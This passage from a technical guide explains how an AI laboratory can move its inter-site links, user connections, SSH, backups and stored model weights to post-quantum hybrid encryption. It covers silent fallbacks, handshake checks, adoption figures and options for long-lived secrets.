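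It also has to find out how the shared secret reached the switches. If an engineer pasted it into an old SSH session, someone who recorded that session could break the SSH key exchange, read the secret and decrypt everything the link has carried under it. A thief who copied the secret from a switch could also decrypt that traffic, because this arrangement has no forward secrecy. MACsec can instead derive its shared secret from a TLS login, but then the link is only as safe as that login's key exchange.

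For IPsec, engineers add an ML-KEM exchange to the gateways' elliptic-curve exchange. The settings may let them mark the ML-KEM exchange as optional, in which case a gateway will skip it without reporting an error if the other gateway doesn't support it. The laboratory should make the ML-KEM exchange mandatory on a link between two of its own sites.

An IPsec tunnel encrypts all traffic between the sites, including traffic from old programs that nobody can update. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare recommends sending such legacy traffic through quantum-safe tunnels, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. The Department of War tells its planners to avoid proxies, devices that add post-quantum encryption for an old system. Data stays vulnerable between the old system and the proxy, and the department counts a system as quantum-resistant only when no part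 of its data's path relies on vulnerable protection.

The department's rule is the better definition of a finished migration. But a tunnel is worth having now if the unprotected stretch stays inside a guarded building, because it stops anyone tapping the cable outside from making a useful recording. If the laboratory buys a tunnel as a service, it should check where the tunnel ends. Cloudflare's tunnels connect customers' sites to its own data centres, so it would be safer to encrypt model weights before they enter the tunnel.

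### Connections from users

Browser makers have done most of the work of moving users' connections to post-quantum encryption, through automatic updates. The laboratory has to turn on a hybrid on its servers, which must run TLS 1.3 because the standard hybrids don't exist for older versions. *RFC 10024*, the internet standard that Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues published in August 2026, defines three hybrids. X25519MLKEM768 is the most widely deployed. SecP384r1MLKEM1024 combines ML-KEM-1024 with the curve P-384 and is the better choice for long-lived secrets where both ends support it.

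Many of an AI company's customers reach its models from their own programs instead of a browser, and those programs use whatever version of TLS their developers installed, which may be years old. The company can find customers with outdated versions in its connection logs and tell them what to update. Since September 2026, Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) has described how Cloudflare customers can see this information in their analytics and logs.

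The laboratory can't yet switch off the old key exchange for the public without cutting off everyone whose software is out of date. It could require the hybrid exchange sooner for customers who send hospital records or government documents, and give everyone else a later deadline.

### Administrators' SSH

SSH deserves early attention because administrators use it to send passwords, keys and sometimes whole checkpoints. OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, has offered a post-quantum hybrid by default since release 9.0 in April 2022. Release 9.9 added a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, which became the default in release 10.0 in April 2025.

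A recent version isn't enough if someone has restricted its list of key exchanges. Administrators often copy such lists from security guides, and a list written in 2019 leaves out every method added since. OpenSSH therefore advises checking the KexAlgorithms setting. From release 10.1, it also warns users when a connection lacks a post-quantum exchange, though they can turn the warning off.

Other programs accept SSH connections too. *OpenSSH 10.1 will issue warnings*, a request filed with the code-hosting company GitLab in 2025, pointed out that GitLab's SSH server could use the ML-KEM hybrid only if GitLab built it with a recent version of the Go programming language and somebody enabled the method by hand. A laboratory could therefore update every machine it administers and still send its source code over a quantum-vulnerable connection.

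### Backups and stored weights

A file encrypted with AES-256 is safe in itself, so the risk depends on how its key was stored or sent. Backup software commonly generates a random key for each file and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with the owner's RSA public key and stores the wrapped key at the front of the file. This is convenient because the machine making the backup never needs the private key.

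Anyone who copies the file also gets the wrapped key. With a quantum computer, they could factor the RSA key, unwrap the file key and decrypt the file without having recorded any network traffic. There is no forward secrecy here either, so if the same RSA key has wrapped ten years of backups, breaking it exposes them all. Breaking the key would take about a week on the machine Gidney describes.

The repair is quick even for a very large file, because the two terabytes of encrypted weights don't change. The owner unwraps the 32-byte file key and wraps it again, using either a hybrid with ML-KEM or an AES-256 key kept inside a tamper-resistant device. The owner then has to delete every older copy that still carries the RSA wrapping, including snapshots and tapes. These steps don't protect a copy that an adversary already has, or a file whose key once crossed a recorded link.

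### One hop that nobody converted

A migration can fail without anyone noticing, because the connection works just as well with the old key exchange. The most common mistake is to convert one part of a path and assume the rest was converted too.

When someone visits a website through Cloudflare, their browser connects to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare needs to fetch anything from the website's own server, called the origin server, it opens a separate connection. The browser's connection can therefore use post-quantum encryption even when the connection to the origin server does not. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that in December 2026, 73 percent of human browser connections used post-quantum encryption, but only 18 percent of origin servers supported it.

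Cloudflare measures the two sides in different units, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains, so multiplying the two figures doesn't show that 13 percent of traffic is protected all the way. If the 18 percent of servers that have converted handled 60 percent of the requests, 60 percent of the traffic on that side would be protected. The owner of an origin server doesn't need to ask Cloudflare to change anything, because Cloudflare probes origins that run TLS 1.3 and uses a post-quantum exchange wherever it finds support, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45*.

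The same gap can exist inside a laboratory. A user's conversation might arrive over a hybrid connection, pass through a load balancer, and then travel to a database in another city over a link that still uses X25519 alone. An adversary would then need to tap only the link to the database.

### Silent fallback and dropped messages

A client normally lists several key exchanges it can use, and the server picks one. If the server's software is old or its settings leave out the hybrid, it picks X25519, and the connection succeeds without post-quantum protection. The same can happen if an office security appliance decrypts staff traffic for inspection and opens its own connection to the outside using an older key exchange.

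An attacker in the middle can't easily force this choice today. At the end of the handshake, TLS checks that both sides saw the same messages, so the connection fails if the attacker has removed the hybrid from the client's list. An attacker who could forge the server's signature during the handshake could get past that check, which is another reason to disable the old exchange completely once the laboratory no longer needs it.

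The size of the client's first message, the ClientHello, causes a different problem. The client's key share for X25519MLKEM768 is 1,216 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519. With the larger key share, the ClientHello usually exceeds the roughly 1,460 bytes that fit in one packet, so it arrives in two pieces. Correct software waits for the second piece, but some software treats the first as a malformed message and closes the connection.

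*Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello* describes an early case from 2023, in which Google's Chromium browser team traced a failure on PayPal's Chinese website to this fault. Such failures are rare. In *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility*, Ahmad (2025) reported that 0.02 percent of the origin servers Cloudflare scanned consistently failed when the message came in two pieces but always worked when it fitted in one.

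The server's larger reply can also cause trouble. A guide on dnsdoh.art describes a fault in the nginx web server that arose in February 2021 from two changes, each reasonable by itself. The fault could stall QUIC connections whose ServerHello didn't fit in one packet. An ordinary ServerHello is about 120 bytes, so almost nobody encountered it until X25519MLKEM768 raised the size to about 1,178 bytes.

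Engineers can tell these failures apart by their symptoms.

| What they see | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No problem at all | Possibly a silent fallback or an unconverted hop | Capture a handshake on every stretch |
| The server closes the connection at once | It can't handle a first message in two pieces | Update the server |
| Connections hang on one route, often through a VPN | The route drops packets above a certain size | Lower the packet size on that route |
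| Requests reach the wrong service | A router looks for the server's name in the first packet only | Update the router |
| SSH prints a warning | The server lacks a hybrid, or its settings exclude one | Check the version, then KexAlgorithms |

The worst response to a failing connection is to turn the hybrid off. *Post-Quantum TLS vs. MTU?* describes an engineer who spent hours on a connection that kept failing, found that the post-quantum key took up most of the first packet, and fixed the problem by disabling the method in Firefox. Such a fix is understandable, but it can stay in place for years. A laboratory should log every such exception, with an owner and an end date.

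Slower connection setup is a smaller concern. Ristic (2026), in *Effect of post-quantum algorithms on networking performance*, finds that the new methods need little extra computation but can add round trips between client and server. *Post-Quantum TLS vs. MTU?* cites a 4 percent increase in handshake time when Chrome introduced the larger first message. A checkpoint takes 40 seconds to cross a 400-gigabit link, so a few extra milliseconds at the start are negligible.

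### Reading a captured handshake

The most reliable test is to check which key-exchange method the two ends agreed on. In TLS 1.3 both hello messages are unencrypted, so a standard packet-capture program can show the method without any keys. The engineer starts the capture, opens a new connection and reads the "key share" field in the ServerHello, which identifies the method.

| Number in the ServerHello | Method | Size of the server's half | Safe from a quantum break of the curve? |
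|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | X25519 alone | 32 bytes | No |
| 23 | P-256 alone | 65 bytes | No |
| 4587 | SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,153 bytes | Yes |
| 4588 | X25519MLKEM768 | 1,120 bytes | Yes |
| 4589 | SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 bytes | Yes |
| 25497 | An early draft of the X25519 hybrid | 1,120 bytes | Yes, but obsolete |
| No key share | A resumed session with no new exchange | None | Only if the earlier session was |

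Some programs show the numbers in hexadecimal, where 4588 is 11EC. Seeing 4588 in the ClientHello proves only that the client offered the hybrid. The server may have declined it.

A server can also send a retry request, which makes the client try again with a different key. This request looks like a ServerHello and names a method but contains no key, so the engineer should read the ServerHello that follows it. Servers are dropping the draft hybrid method, so clients that support only that version need attention. They will fall back to X25519 when they connect to a server that supports only the final version.

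A test can also give a misleading result if the client resumes a session that began before the change, because it might then skip the new exchange. TLS lets a server issue resumption keys that last up to a week, so engineers should cancel old ones when they turn on the hybrid, and test with a client that has none saved.

They should then run the opposite test with a client that offers only X25519, which must fail to connect if the link has been fully migrated. They should repeat both tests on every machine behind a load balancer, because a server with old settings will still use the old key exchange for its share of the traffic.

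*Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) and SSH/TLS* explains that `ssh -Q kex` lists the key-exchange methods an SSH client can use, and `ssh -vvv` shows which one a connection uses. In IPsec, the gateways' first two messages are unencrypted and include the methods they selected, so ML-KEM should appear in both the offer and the reply. MACsec with a shared secret has no public-key exchange to capture, so the engineer has to inspect the cipher setting and ask where the secret came from.

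A captured handshake can't show whether the keys were random. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if one faulty random-number generator supplies both halves of a hybrid, a leak through one half weakens the other. The laboratory therefore needs a well-tested cryptographic library as well as the right number in the capture.

### How far the change has got

Browsers are well ahead of the equipment behind them.

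| What has changed | Share using or supporting post-quantum encryption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Human traffic reaching Cloudflare | Just over half | Late October 2025 |
| Human traffic reaching Cloudflare | 73% | December 2026 |
| Origin servers behind Cloudflare | 18% | December 2026 |
| SSH servers worldwide | 8% | June 2026 |

The SSH figure comes from Rik Ferguson of Forescout, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Raise Security Concerns with Procurement Now, Because Quantum Can't Wait*. It had risen by two percentage points in a year, and at that pace the rest would take another 46 years. The software has been ready since 2022, so old machines and old settings must cause most of the delay. None of these figures cover private links between data centres, because outsiders can't scan them.

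Companies have brought forward their deadlines for post-quantum migration. In March 2026, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set a target of 2029. That spring, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noted that the deadline was 33 months away and that nobody had previously set such an aggressive one. Microsoft has the same target. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

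The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to finish in the first half of 2027. That left them less than seven months. The companies have not published a list of the systems involved or defined "finished", so outsiders will find it hard to check the result. Outsiders could test the public connections with a packet capture, but not the links that carry the weights.

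Some scepticism about such announcements is fair. Gregory Carpenter of the consultancy CW-Pensec told Infosecurity Magazine in August that several large organisations were doing more "quantum signalling" than actual work. Cloudflare's figures are better evidence than any target, because they measure connections.

Google has also recommended that engineers prioritize signatures and other forms of authentication, and Cloudflare made a similar case in April, but both had already deployed post-quantum encryption widely. A laboratory that still uses X25519 alone on the links between its sites should add post-quantum encryption first, because a collector can record anything sent before then and may be able to decrypt it later.

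### Traffic that someone has already recorded

Changing the encryption does not affect existing recordings, but the laboratory can make some of them less useful. It should start by replacing any password, permanent access key or MACsec secret that crossed a quantum-vulnerable link, and make sure the old ones stop working everywhere. It must move the link to post-quantum encryption before sending the replacements over it, or the collector will be able to recover those too.

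The laboratory can't replace the rest of the contents in this way, so it should plan as if somebody will eventually publish them. For each long-lived item, it can ask what it would do if the item were published in 2035. If weights from 2026 still run in a hospital's diagnostic equipment, the owner can arrange to replace the model before then. If a message described a weakness in a widely used cipher, the researchers can press the cipher's users to switch to another. A government customer may need to know that an informant's name crossed a vulnerable link, since it might have to relocate the informant.

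Nothing will help with a medical diagnosis. The company can only avoid adding to the harm, which is a reason to send less data from now on.

A company can easily reduce how much its backups expose by sending only new data. If it sends a full copy of its stored conversations to another site every week, each conversation crosses the cable 52 times a year, and anyone who records and decrypts one copy gets every conversation in it. If it sends only new conversations, each one crosses once, and a collector who misses that transfer misses the conversation. Similarly, a laboratory can process sensitive records where it collects them and send only the results, or remove names before it makes a copy.

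### Secrets that have to last for decades

If information must stay secret for fifty years, a laboratory may not want to rely on any key exchange that an outsider can record. It has several alternatives, and for each it should check what someone outside its buildings could still collect.

| Arrangement | What an outsider could record | What they would need to read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid encryption over a shared line | The key exchange and all the encrypted data | A break of both ML-KEM and the curve |
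| The same over dedicated fibre | The same, if they can reach the cable | The same |
| Hybrid encryption with a hand-delivered key mixed in | The same | Both breaks, and a stolen copy of the key |
| Encrypted drives carried by courier | Nothing from the cable, but a copy of any drive they can get hold of | The drive's AES-256 key |
| Full physical isolation | No network traffic | An insider, or equipment that leaks signals |

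Dedicated fibre adds less security than its price suggests, as the tapping of Google's private links showed. Measuring the light won't reliably reveal a careful tap, because a tap that takes 1 percent of the light weakens the signal by only 0.04 decibels, about as much as an extra 220 metres of good fibre would. Dedicated fibre is a much better safeguard between two buildings on one guarded site, where the owner can inspect the whole cable.

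Delivering keys by hand is a larger improvement. On the illustrative figures given earlier for a fifty-year secret, a hybrid alone leaves a risk of about 14 percent. If a spy has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing the delivered key, mixing that key into the hybrid cuts the risk to 0.7 percent. The risk falls this far only if stealing the key takes a separate operation from breaking the hybrid.

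In its November 2025 memo, the Department of War nevertheless wants commercial systems to stop relying on such keys by the end of 2030. A separate rule in the memo sets the same deadline for protocols that agree on or distribute keys by symmetric methods alone, with an extra year for systems registered in an NSA programme that protects classified data with commercial products.

Mondaq's summary of this second rule as a phase-out of "symmetric keys" is too broad. The memo concerns how two devices come to share a key, and AES-256, a symmetric cipher, remains on the NSA's list. The department's worries about wider access to keys and longer use of them are good reasons not to rely on a delivered key alone. They are weaker reasons not to add a delivered key to a hybrid, because a thief who stole that key would still have to break the hybrid. The memo has no explicit rule on adding one, so a laboratory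 selling to the department should ask before offering it.

Carrying the data on drives also keeps the encrypted data off the network, and it can be fast. Ten 30-terabyte drives carried by road for four hours move 300 terabytes at an average of 167 gigabits per second, though filling and reading the drives would add several hours. The laboratory should encrypt the drives with AES-256 and send the key by a different courier. If it sends the key over a network instead, a spy who copies a drive on the road and records the connection has everything needed for a later attack.

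Couriers suit occasional transfers, such as moving a set of medical records to the site that will train on it. The computers in a training run spread across two cities have to exchange data continuously, so they need an encrypted circuit, with a delivered key mixed in where the data justifies it.

Full isolation is the only arrangement here that leaves no traffic between sites to record. The laboratory keeps the data, the computers and the people who use them in one guarded building with no outside connection. This could make sense if a safety test has produced working instructions for a biological weapon, or if a model has been trained on the names of informants. It would be hard to run a commercial product that way, and a model moved out of the building still contains whatever it has memorised.

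Isolated computers still need software updates, which somebody has to carry in. The Stuxnet worm reached the computers of an Iranian uranium plant on removable drives, even though the plant had no internet connection. An isolated site therefore has to inspect everything that enters as carefully as everything that leaves. It also has to search for radio equipment that could let a computer inside transmit data.
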